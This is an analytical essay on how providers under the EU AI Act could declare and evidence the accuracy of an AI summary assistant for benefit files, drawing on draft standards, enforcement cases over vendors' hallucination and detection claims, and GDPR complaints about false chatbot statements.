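AESIA wrote its non-binding guide to help providers in the meantime. Under the guide, providers select metrics that suit their model, assess statistical significance, and record the metrics and their thresholds in the technical documentation. The guide's two running examples are a detector of false reports and a system for employee promotions, so it offers little direct help with scoring a summary.

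### The draft on language systems

Work on evaluating language systems is much further along. ISO and IEC have drafted an international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 23282, which CEN and CENELEC are also considering as a European standard. The German enquiry ran from 4 September to 4 November 2026, according to DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026). According to ETUC's newsletter, the draft gives guidance on selecting, carrying out and interpreting evaluation methods, and sets requirements for applying the metrics and for the technical resources. A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 23281, provides the list of language tasks that Davenport thought standards would need.

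The draft costs at least €229.30, but DIN publishes its table of contents for free. The headings for "sequence generation" list BLEU, ROUGE, perplexity (how well a model predicts a text), character and word error rates, BERTScore and COMET. Of these metrics, a deployer can use only the error rates to tell how many mistakes to expect.

Other headings look more promising for a summary assistant. There are clauses on human evaluation, quality criteria and error criteria, and separate clauses on question answering, summarisation, free text generation and constrained text generation. But three of the four human evaluation protocols named in the headings are listening tests for speech or other audio. The fourth is the mean opinion score, the average of individual ratings.

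A clause on systems with several components could also matter. Suppose the assistant reads scanned letters and then writes the summary. If it reads 98% of files correctly, and 97% of the summaries written from correctly read files are sound, only about 95% of files get through both steps without an error. A provider that tested only the writing step, on typed text, would declare 97%.

Judging by the page numbers, speaker recognition gets about four pages and summarisation about one. The requirements for test data and computing resources share one page, although the choice of test files can change a declared figure more than the choice of metric.

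No heading names factuality, hallucination or calibration, but the draft may still cover them. The clause on error criteria could include false statements, and the one on summarisation could include omissions. The heading "claim and fact extraction" refers to pulling claims out of documents, not checking whether they are true, so it doesn't show that the draft covers factuality.

### Projects for generative systems

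ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is a project on the quality of systems that turn a text prompt into text, such as the summary assistant. The proposal, in *Testing of AI* from BSI, the British standards body, lists hallucination among the new risks of generative AI and summarisation among its uses. It justifies a separate document on the grounds that generated output is "less bounded and predictable" than that of other AI, and that testers' current methods have little in common.

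The proposal covers benchmarking, for which it relies on ISO/IEC 23282, and red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. Red teaming doesn't yield an error rate for ordinary use, because testers choose prompts to cause failures. A provider could use the findings in another part of the instructions for use, the list of foreseeable circumstances that can reduce accuracy.

The proposers have also ruled out specific quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts, so a provider that tested 50 prompts and one that tested 5,000 might both be able to follow the finished document. The project is at stage 20.00, an early stage, with a draft prepared by a working group, according to ISO's *Testing of AI*. The result will be a technical specification, which has less formal standing than a full international standard.

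ISO/IEC 25590 will give guidance on measuring the quality of generative AI applications' output in light of their context and use. In November 2024, national bodies began voting on whether to start the project, according to Genorma's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, and Luxembourg's July 2026 list still listed it as under development. ETUC's newsletter mentions two newer projects. ISO/IEC 26200 would set out testing methods and performance criteria for large language models, and ISO/IEC 26582 would cover how to assess an AI system's functional correctness, which is close to what the Commission means by accuracy. ISO/IEC 26582 was still a proposal in February 2026.

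Following one of these international documents gives a provider a presumption of conformity only if CEN and CENELEC adopt the document and the Commission cites it. The Commission has already found ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for this purpose. Its goals and definitions don't match the Act's quality management requirements, so the Commission requested a separate European standard. A supplier's ISO certificate may be worth having, but a benefits office shouldn't take it as proof that the assistant complies with Article 15.

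### American guidance on benchmarks

In the United States, NIST published an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists three groups of voluntary practices in the draft: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, deploy or independently test AI, but also for people who read evaluation reports before buying a system.

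The draft aims to support evaluations that are valid, transparent and reproducible. Reproducibility affects what a provider must disclose, because an outsider can repeat a test of the summary assistant only if she knows the exact configuration, the number of runs, the scoring instructions and the test files. The provider can't publish applicants' files because they are confidential, but it could describe how it sampled them so that an auditor could sample a comparable set from another office.

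There may also be no automated benchmark for benefit files. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, published a best-practice document whose scope excludes building evaluations and interpreting their results. The document may help a team run an existing test competently, but the provider would still have to decide whether the test suits its files and what the score means for a benefits office.

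A NIST draft from August 2026 comes closer to what the provider needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations around what they want to measure. NIST offers this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

### A numerical rule from China

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy. The English translation is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

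An appendix sets minimum sizes for the collections of questions that testers use:

| Purpose of the questions | Minimum number | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 |
| Checking that the model refuses when it should | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks |
| Checking that the model answers when it should | 500 | 20 for each listed type of topic |

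The 90% figure is for a test of content safety, not accuracy. The standard's separate clause on accuracy contains no number. It requires providers to take technical measures to reduce errors and bring the content closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", although mainstream perception can be wrong.

The 31 risks cover accuracy in one place, which lists content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge as a risk for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. A tester needs only 20 questions on this risk. If a medical service got all 20 badly wrong and passed the other 1,980, it would score 99%.

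Even a numerical rule leaves open how to treat sampling error and how hard the questions should be. If testers ask all 2,000 questions once and 90% of the outputs pass, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, assuming the outputs are independent. A service with a true rate of exactly 90% would therefore pass about half the time. Regulators could require the lower end of the interval to reach 90%, in which case a service would need to score a little over 91% in the test. The provider can also raise its score by writing easier questions, because the appendix sets the number of questions for each risk but not their difficulty.

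It is unclear how much the rule changes in practice. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely, and the appendix with the question numbers is only "for reference". CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview of several such standards, attributes them to the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

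The paired refusal tests would still be worth copying for accuracy. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first set of 500 and fails the second. A provider could similarly test the summary assistant with some questions that can't be answered from the file and others that can. It would then declare how often the assistant answers the first kind and how often it declines the second.

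### Should a standard set the threshold?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European accuracy standard to support "procedural compliance" and leave the hard choices to providers, and ultimately to enforcement agencies. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid questions of value, and that researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates or trade-offs across the many uses of AI. They fear that providers will then rely on the tests common in machine learning research, which compare models with each other. Such a test can show that one model summarises better than another without showing that either is good enough for a benefits office.

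The presumption of conformity could make this worse. Suppose the provider fully follows a procedural standard, decides that a serious error in one summary out of ten is acceptable, and meets that target. If the standard's annex maps the procedure to the requirement for an appropriate level of accuracy, the provider gains a legal advantage, because the authority has to prove that one in ten is too many even though the standard contains no level to measure it against.

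A good reply is that no single threshold could fit all uses. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026) gives the example of software that estimates people's disposable income. One company uses the estimates to target advertisements, and a bank uses them to decide on home loans. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) likewise interprets the Act to mean that uses with different risks may need different facets of accuracy.

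Even for a single product, the acceptable error rate can depend on how it is used. Serious errors in 5% of summaries might be tolerable in an office where officials also read the whole file, but not in one where they read only the summary. A general minimum accuracy of 95% would be needlessly strict for some systems and dangerously lax for others. It would also give providers a reason to test on easy files.

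This reply is convincing about thresholds, but much of the information needed to check an accuracy figure doesn't depend on how the system is used. Every provider could state how it drew its test files, how many it used, the margin of error, who judged the outputs, what happened to declined requests, and the threshold it applied. A standard could require all of this without fixing a level of accuracy. It could also set a minimum sample size for claims about rare errors, since the arithmetic is the same for loans and benefits.

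Thresholds could then go into narrower standards for particular uses, where the people affected can argue about a specific number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt this will happen, because they expect even task-specific standards to avoid explicit guidance on risks and values. For benefit summaries, officials and applicants would probably want different thresholds, and a committee of engineers has no obvious authority to choose between them.

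The drafts are confidential while the working groups write them, so most deployers will not see what Part 4 requires until it goes to enquiry. A benefits office that wants to influence the draft before then can apply through its national standards body to send an expert.

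## What happened when accuracy claims were tested or challenged?

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has yet enforced Article 15 against an accuracy declaration. But companies have advertised accuracy figures for years, and a state attorney general, a group of university researchers and the US consumer protection agency have each disputed some of them. In Europe, a privacy group has instead complained about individual false statements.

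### A severe error in fewer than 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises a patient's condition and treatment for hospital staff, much as the summary assistant summarises benefit files. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and, as Healthcare Dive reported, a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The two figures are the same, so a hospital couldn't tell whether Pieces was making one claim or two without knowing how "critical" differed from "severe".

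The hospital also needed to know whether the severe hallucination rate was per summary or per claim. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. If the rate is per summary, up to 54 of them could contain a severe hallucination. If it is per claim, and each summary has 20 claims, the number rises to about 1,080.

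Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company and announced the outcome in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). His office found the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. The announcement gives no alternative error rate, so readers can't tell from it how often the software was wrong.

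Pieces resolved the allegations by signing an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise to the authority, and no court ruled on the matter. The company denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate, and pointed out that the agreement was not a financial settlement. It also said the press release misrepresented the agreement.

Under the assurance, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative products, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it. The Attorney General says Pieces also agreed to ensure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the products. The company doesn't have to reach any particular error rate or adopt anyone else's definition of "severe". It could keep advertising 1 in 100,000 if it explained the figure and the figure was not misleading.

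Proving the advertised rate would take about 300,000 checked outputs without a severe hallucination. Disproving it could take far fewer. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000 summaries, clinicians who read 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe hallucination. If the advertised rate was right, they would have only a 3% chance. But the clinicians and the company would have to agree that the error was severe. A company that counts only errors that harmed a patient can accept that a summary was badly wrong and still defend its rate.

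### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, began selling AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database of cases and statutes and passes the results to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said on a podcast that the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

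The vendors used "hallucination" to mean different things. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined hallucinations as answers that sound plausible but are "completely false". LexisNexis's claim covered the links to its citations. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), its product chief said that users can open and review any linked citation, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation.

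In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the tools against a wider definition of hallucination, which covered any response that contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the response said. They pointed out that, under the narrow definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. When they asked LexisNexis's tool about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case.

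The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered the list publicly before testing the tools, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools got wrong.

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 depended on the place or the date, for instance because courts disagree or a later case overturned an earlier one.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
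- 22 contained a mistaken premise.

People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. Another grader relabelled 48 of the responses using only the written instructions and agreed with the original label on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
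| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without a citation. The last column is calculated from the others and shows a difference between Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI, which look equally reliable in the column before it. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI mainly because it gave so few full answers. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more than any of the three legal tools. The journal version of the study (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) kept the same headline rates.

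With 202 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI's rate of 17%, and from about 27% to 40% for Westlaw's 33%. Westlaw was therefore clearly worse on questions like these, but part of the difference may be due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly over the words, about 26% of 350-word answers would have contained at least one. On that rough calculation, length explains a little over half of the gap.

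Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's actual holding in *Robers v. U.S.*, and reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The decisions are real, so a lawyer who checked only that they existed would have missed the errors. Faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a search that missed the most relevant sources.

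#### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. As LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out, the study quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" but tested Ask Practical Law AI, a product he had not been talking about. Thomson Reuters added that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for searching primary law. These objections were fair. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains most of its incomplete answers. However, Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. It granted access after the criticism, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

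Dahn then replied on the Thomson Reuters blog that the researchers had used types of question that the company "very rarely or never" sees. In the company's own tests on hundreds of real questions, the tool was about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Magesh and colleagues partly agree with Dahn. They designed their questions to be challenging and do not offer their rates as an estimate for all legal queries, since only the companies know what lawyers ask.

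Scoring rules can't account for the whole gap between 90% and 42%, because even if every incomplete answer counted as a success, Westlaw's tool would have scored only 67% on the Stanford questions. The choice of questions surely explains some of the rest, but perhaps less than Dahn suggested. Across the tools, accuracy was highest on the most artificial questions, which were those with a mistaken premise, and hallucinations were also common on ordinary research questions. The 90% may still be right for Westlaw's customers in 2024, but a law firm could not check it, because Dahn's post doesn't include the questions or define an accurate answer.

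LexisNexis objected that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that a newer version released in late April had fixed many of the problems. It also used the study as advertising in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which announced that its tool gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' product. The arithmetic is correct (65% against about 20%), but Thomson Reuters had called that product unsuitable for the task.

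No authority intervened, so nobody had to withdraw or correct any claims. Dahn accepted that the product could be "more explicit about specific limitations" and proposed a consortium to develop shared benchmarks. LexisNexis said that it promised "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. Even that claim may have been too strong, because Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025.

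All these products have changed since, so the rates are not a sound basis for choosing one today. The same dispute would probably arise even with better tools. The companies and the researchers could each defend their own figures because they disagreed about what counts as an error, which product was meant for which task, and which questions are typical.

### A detector with two possible answers

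Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that classifies text as written by a person or an AI. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers, who paid $49 a month for unlimited use. Workado advertised that the tool was right 98.3% of the time on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and GPT-4, and that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia.

This is accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of correct answers. Each text has one true label, so which answers are correct is not open to debate.

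The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged Workado's 98.3% accuracy claim as deceptive advertising. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traced the company's tool to a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published their test results online. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results for academic text, but their best result on non-academic text was 74.5%. Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

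The FTC therefore didn't need to test anything. Even without the students' results, an investigator could have refuted the claim in an afternoon by collecting ten texts from people she trusts, generating ten more and running all 20 through the detector. If a detector is right 98.3% of the time, the chance that it gets five or more of them wrong is less than 1 in 50,000. To challenge a summariser's 98% accuracy figure in the same way, she would first have to settle what counts as a claim, which errors matter and who judges them, and then have somebody read the source files.

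The case also shows how easily an accuracy figure for a tool with two possible answers can be misreported. The complaint gives another result for non-academic text: the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. That figure doesn't cover how the tool classified human writing, yet the FTC's press release on the proposed order called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. That description fits the 74.5% figure instead.

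The difference matters to a student whose teacher uses such a tool. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. The complaint's description of the tool as barely better than a coin toss suits a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch her AI-written copy. For the student, a coin toss would be far worse than the tool, because it would wrongly flag half of the human texts.

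Workado settled, so this case didn't produce a court ruling either. The FTC commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. According to the FTC's explanation of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), that evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also post a description of the evidence on a product's web page within a day of making such a claim there, a duty that would be useful for any accuracy figure. The company must keep the evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance. With some exceptions, the order lasts 20 years.

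The orders against Workado and Pieces required each company to be able to explain its accuracy number. Workado was also required to back its number with evidence that fits the product's actual use. Neither authority set a minimum accuracy.

### One false statement about one person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The story was invented, but it gave his full name and included true details of his life. An accuracy table would not identify his case, and even if OpenAI could show that ChatGPT is right about 99.9% of people, that would not address what it said about him.

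Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. This duty applies to information about a particular person. Suppose a benefits office produces 10,000 summaries a year with 20 claims each, and 98% of the claims are true. The other 4,000 claims are false, and most will be about identifiable applicants, who can ask the office to correct their files.

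The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses different terms for the two ideas. "Accuracy" is the legal principle about personal data, while "statistical accuracy" is how often an AI system gives the right answer. In the ICO's view, a system doesn't have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the principle, but organisations should record its outputs as statistically informed guesses, not facts. This works well for a credit score, which people know is a prediction. It is harder to apply to a sentence such as "Ms Novak pays €940 a month", which looks like a fact copied from her lease. An office could label the whole summary as a machine's draft, but the official who decides the claim may still treat its contents as established.

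Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, find that European data protection authorities rely heavily on accuracy as the remedy for hallucination. They warn of an "accuracy paradox" in which people trust a system more and check it less as it makes fewer mistakes, so the remaining mistakes can do more harm. They object only to treating accuracy as sufficient, not to making systems more accurate. An official who has found no error in 200 summaries has some reason to stop opening the files, so an error in the 201st could go unnoticed and harm the applicant.

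#### The complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong birthday for the group's founder, according to IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024). It also accused OpenAI of failing to give access to the personal data that ChatGPT processes. The Austrian authority tried to settle the case, then concluded that it was not its to decide. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The complaint was still pending late that year.

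In the later case, Holmen's, noyb asked the Norwegian authority in March 2025 to make OpenAI erase the false murder story and adjust its model so that it stops producing such errors. This complaint also went to Ireland, because under the GDPR the authority in the country of a company's main European office normally takes the lead. To prevent this, noyb (2025) had argued in the complaint that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably "just a pro forma office" in a shared building and did not control the model. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

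The Irish authority may first have to decide whether the accuracy principle applies at all. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen argues that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. Holmen has a strong case on that test, since ChatGPT presented the murders as fact and attached them to his name and real details about him. The result would presumably be different for a crime story that a user requested about a neighbour.

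A false output is also harder to correct than an ordinary record, such as a line in a benefits applicant's file. OpenAI probably has no such line to correct because, as Jansen explains, a model that hallucinates generates new content rather than reproducing a false record. Deleting the output would not stop the model from producing something similar later. If OpenAI retrained the model, it could only offer statistical evidence that the falsehood had become rare, even though the law protects one person against one statement. For example, if someone asked about Holmen 300 times and got no false accusation, that would support a rate below about 1%.

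European authorities have not yet set a firm precedent. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR breaches connected with ChatGPT. A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the ruling rests almost entirely on one procedural point, so it offers little guidance on what accuracy requires of a chatbot. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

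A person harmed by one wrong answer has had more success under ordinary private law. Li and colleagues mention a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could claim a discount after his flight. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. He needed only a screenshot of the answer and the airline's real policy, and the chatbot's accuracy with other passengers did not matter.

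## Can a declaration support meaningful oversight?

Four parties might use the summary assistant's accuracy declaration, each for a different purpose. A benefits office has to choose a product and notice if it gets worse. An assessor, such as an auditor the office hires, has to repeat the provider's test. An authority has to show that the provider broke the law, if it did. An applicant has to contest a refusal that rests on a faulty summary. Oversight is meaningful if each of them has a realistic chance of succeeding.

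These jobs suggest five tests for a declaration:

- It should be specific. Unless the office knows which task, version and files the figure covers, and what counted as an error, it can't compare two products.
- It should be repeatable. An assessor with similar files should be able to run the same test and get a similar result.
- It should be refutable. Some possible result of that second test has to show that the figure was wrong. No number of errors can contradict "highly accurate".
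- It should be relevant to harm. The figure should count the errors that could cost an applicant her benefit, and show whether some groups suffer more of them.
- It should be current. A figure for version 3.2 is of little use to an office that now runs version 3.4.

### Where the law relies on the figure

Nobody outside the provider has to check the declared accuracy figure before the assistant goes on sale. Under Article 43 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, including those for public benefits. The Act requires outside assessment for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards, and for some regulated products. The Commission may extend this requirement to the other Annex III uses, but must first consider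 whether enough assessment bodies exist. For now, the CE marking on a summary assistant doesn't mean that anyone has repeated the provider's test.

The benefits office needs the figure before it deploys the assistant. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, taking into account the information in the provider's instructions, and to send the results to the authority. If the office expects to produce 10,000 summaries a year and the declared share with serious errors is 5%, it should plan for about 500 such summaries. It can't make that calculation from "95% accurate", because the other 5% could refer to claims, summaries or benchmark questions.

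Article 26 requires the office to monitor the assistant "on the basis of the instructions for use". Monitoring requires a baseline, and the declared figure is the obvious one. The office must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This is hard to judge without a description of the test files. If the office has reason to think the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor.

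Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the assistant throughout its lifetime, collecting and analysing performance data to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. It then proposed dropping the prescribed plan to give providers more flexibility, according to a Council of the EU document. The final version calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*), three months before the accuracy requirement starts to apply to systems like this one.

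Article 72 doesn't require providers to sample outputs at random, so a provider might rely on complaints instead. If an office had 500 serious errors in 10,000 outputs a year, it might notice and report only 20 of them, and the error rate would appear to be 0.2% instead of 5%.

#### Suppliers of the underlying model

Most providers of a summary assistant would rent its language model from another company. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* covered the negotiations over the 2026 amendment, in which parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and to make breaches punishable. The final text explicitly names AI models and allows fines for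 breaches.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes information that suppliers might share to support an accuracy claim, such as average performance, how much it varies between contexts and over time, how the supplier measured it, and events that could reduce it. Schnurr notes that a provider can in principle test the finished system without this information. The supplier's average would be a poor substitute for that test because it covers other tasks. The provider mainly needs to know about changes, since a new model version can immediately make the declared figure out of date.

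Schnurr therefore wants contracts to require the supplier to tell the provider about updates without being asked, because the provider may not know that anything has changed. The contracts would also let the provider ask the supplier questions when it investigates a problem of its own.

Both arrangements are harder to set up when several companies are involved. A provider that reaches the model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer. If the assistant calls a search engine, the search company may not know that it is supplying a high-risk system. Schnurr suggests that the duty should cover only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the system, and that companies should pass information along the chain. That is practical, but the provider would then learn of a model update only if the cloud company passed the news on. His paper appeared in a series that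 received support or input from members of the think tank CERRE, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and such companies would benefit from a narrow duty.

#### Authorities and applicants

If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think the assistant presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the assistant complies with the Act. It can demand full access to the documentation and the test data. If it finds a breach, it can order the provider to correct or withdraw the assistant, normally within 15 working days. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

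If the authority can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. When one company develops both the model and the assistant, the AI Office generally supervises the assistant itself.

The authority could compare the figure in a precise declaration with the signed test reports in the provider's files and with the results of a new test, but a vague declaration gives it little to compare.

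The applicant has less use for the figure. The office must inform her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. If the decision harms her, she can ask under Article 86 for an explanation of the system's role, and anyone can complain to the authority under Article 85. To show that her own summary was wrong, she needs the summary and her file. The office must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, so it may have deleted them before a late appeal. A declaration can still help her if it shows a weakness relevant to her case, such as a high error rate on files with foreign documents.

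### Two declarations for the same assistant

The weak declaration is "95% accurate". The strong one is below, and all of its numbers are invented.

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarising a housing benefit applicant's file for the official who decides the claim |
| Excluded uses | Recommending a decision, answering questions about benefit law, handwritten files, files over 40 pages |
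| Version | Assistant 3.2, with the language model, prompt and settings of 1 September 2027 |
| Test population | 1,500 files, drawn at random from all eligible files that 60 benefits offices closed between January and June 2027. Eligible files made up 82% of the offices' files |
| Unit | One summary per file, from a single run |
| Error classes | Serious: a false statement or omission that could change the decision or the amount. Minor: any other false statement, or omission of a fact on the graders' checklist |
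| Abstentions | The assistant declined 60 files (4%), of which 40 contained a document in a foreign language. The results below exclude them |
| Overall result | Serious errors in 72 of 1,440 summaries: 5.0% (95% interval 4.0–6.3%). In 45 of the 72, the error was an omission. Another 310 summaries (22%) had only minor errors |
| By language | No foreign-language documents: 48 of 1,200, or 4.0% (3.0–5.3%). At least one: 24 of 240, or 10.0% (6.8–14.4%) |
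| By group | Applicants who report a disability: 16 of 200, or 8.0% (5.0–12.6%). Others: 56 of 1,240, or 4.5% (3.5–5.8%) |
| Graders | Two benefits officers from outside the company read each file and summary, and a third settled disagreements. In a separate check, they found 92 of 100 planted serious errors |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, prompt or settings, after a change in housing benefit law, or when a quarterly check of 100 random summaries finds serious errors in 10 or more |

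Both declarations could be true of the same assistant, since 95% of the summaries had no serious error, but the strong one is far more useful to an office. For example, if half of the office's files contain foreign-language documents, it should expect serious errors in about 7% of summaries, not 5%. The office can also correct for the errors that graders miss. Dividing 5.0% by their 92% catch rate gives an error rate of about 5.4%, assuming they raised no false alarms.

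An assessor could repeat the test behind the strong declaration by drawing new files from the same offices, if the provider shared the checklist and grading instructions. New graders would disagree with the old ones about some summaries, but the rates should be similar. The "95% accurate" declaration doesn't describe its test, so an assessor would have to ask the provider what the test was before repeating it.

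An authority can also refute the strong declaration. Suppose its graders check 300 new summaries from eligible files and find serious errors in 30. Even if the true rate were 6.3%, the top of the declared interval, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding 30 or more. The authority would have good evidence that the declared figure doesn't hold for the assistant now in use. If the provider had made only the weak declaration, it could answer that the 95% referred to claims, or to easier files. The weak declaration probably also breaches Article 13, which requires the provider to state the metrics.

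On harm, the strong declaration shows that most serious errors are omissions and that disabled applicants suffer more of them. It could still miss a problem because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn, results for separate characteristics can hide poor performance for people who combine them. If disability and foreign documents are unrelated, only about 33 of the 1,440 summaries concern disabled applicants with foreign documents, too few for a useful error rate. A provider that suspects a problem with this group would have to test extra files for such applicants.

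The retesting rule helps keep the figure current, but a quarterly check can miss a change. If the true rate is 5%, a check has about a 3% chance of triggering an unnecessary retest. If the rate doubles to 10%, a single check has a 55% chance of triggering a retest, and the chance that at least one of two checks does so is about 80%. An office that wanted to catch the change sooner would have to check more summaries.

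A table like this is too long for an official to read before each case, but the provider could put one sentence above it: "About 1 summary in 20 has an error that could change the decision, or 1 in 10 if the file contains a foreign-language document."

### How different kinds of figure do on the tests

The strong declaration uses an error rate from human graders. A provider could declare other figures, and each has a weak point.

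| Figure | Specific | Repeatable | Refutable | Relevant to harm | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching score, such as ROUGE | Yes, if the reference summaries are available | Very easily | Yes, but a wrong score proves little about errors | Barely | Cheap to update |
| Error rate from people who read the file | Yes, once the error classes are clear | Yes, with some disagreement | Yes | Yes, if it includes omissions and severity | Expensive to update |
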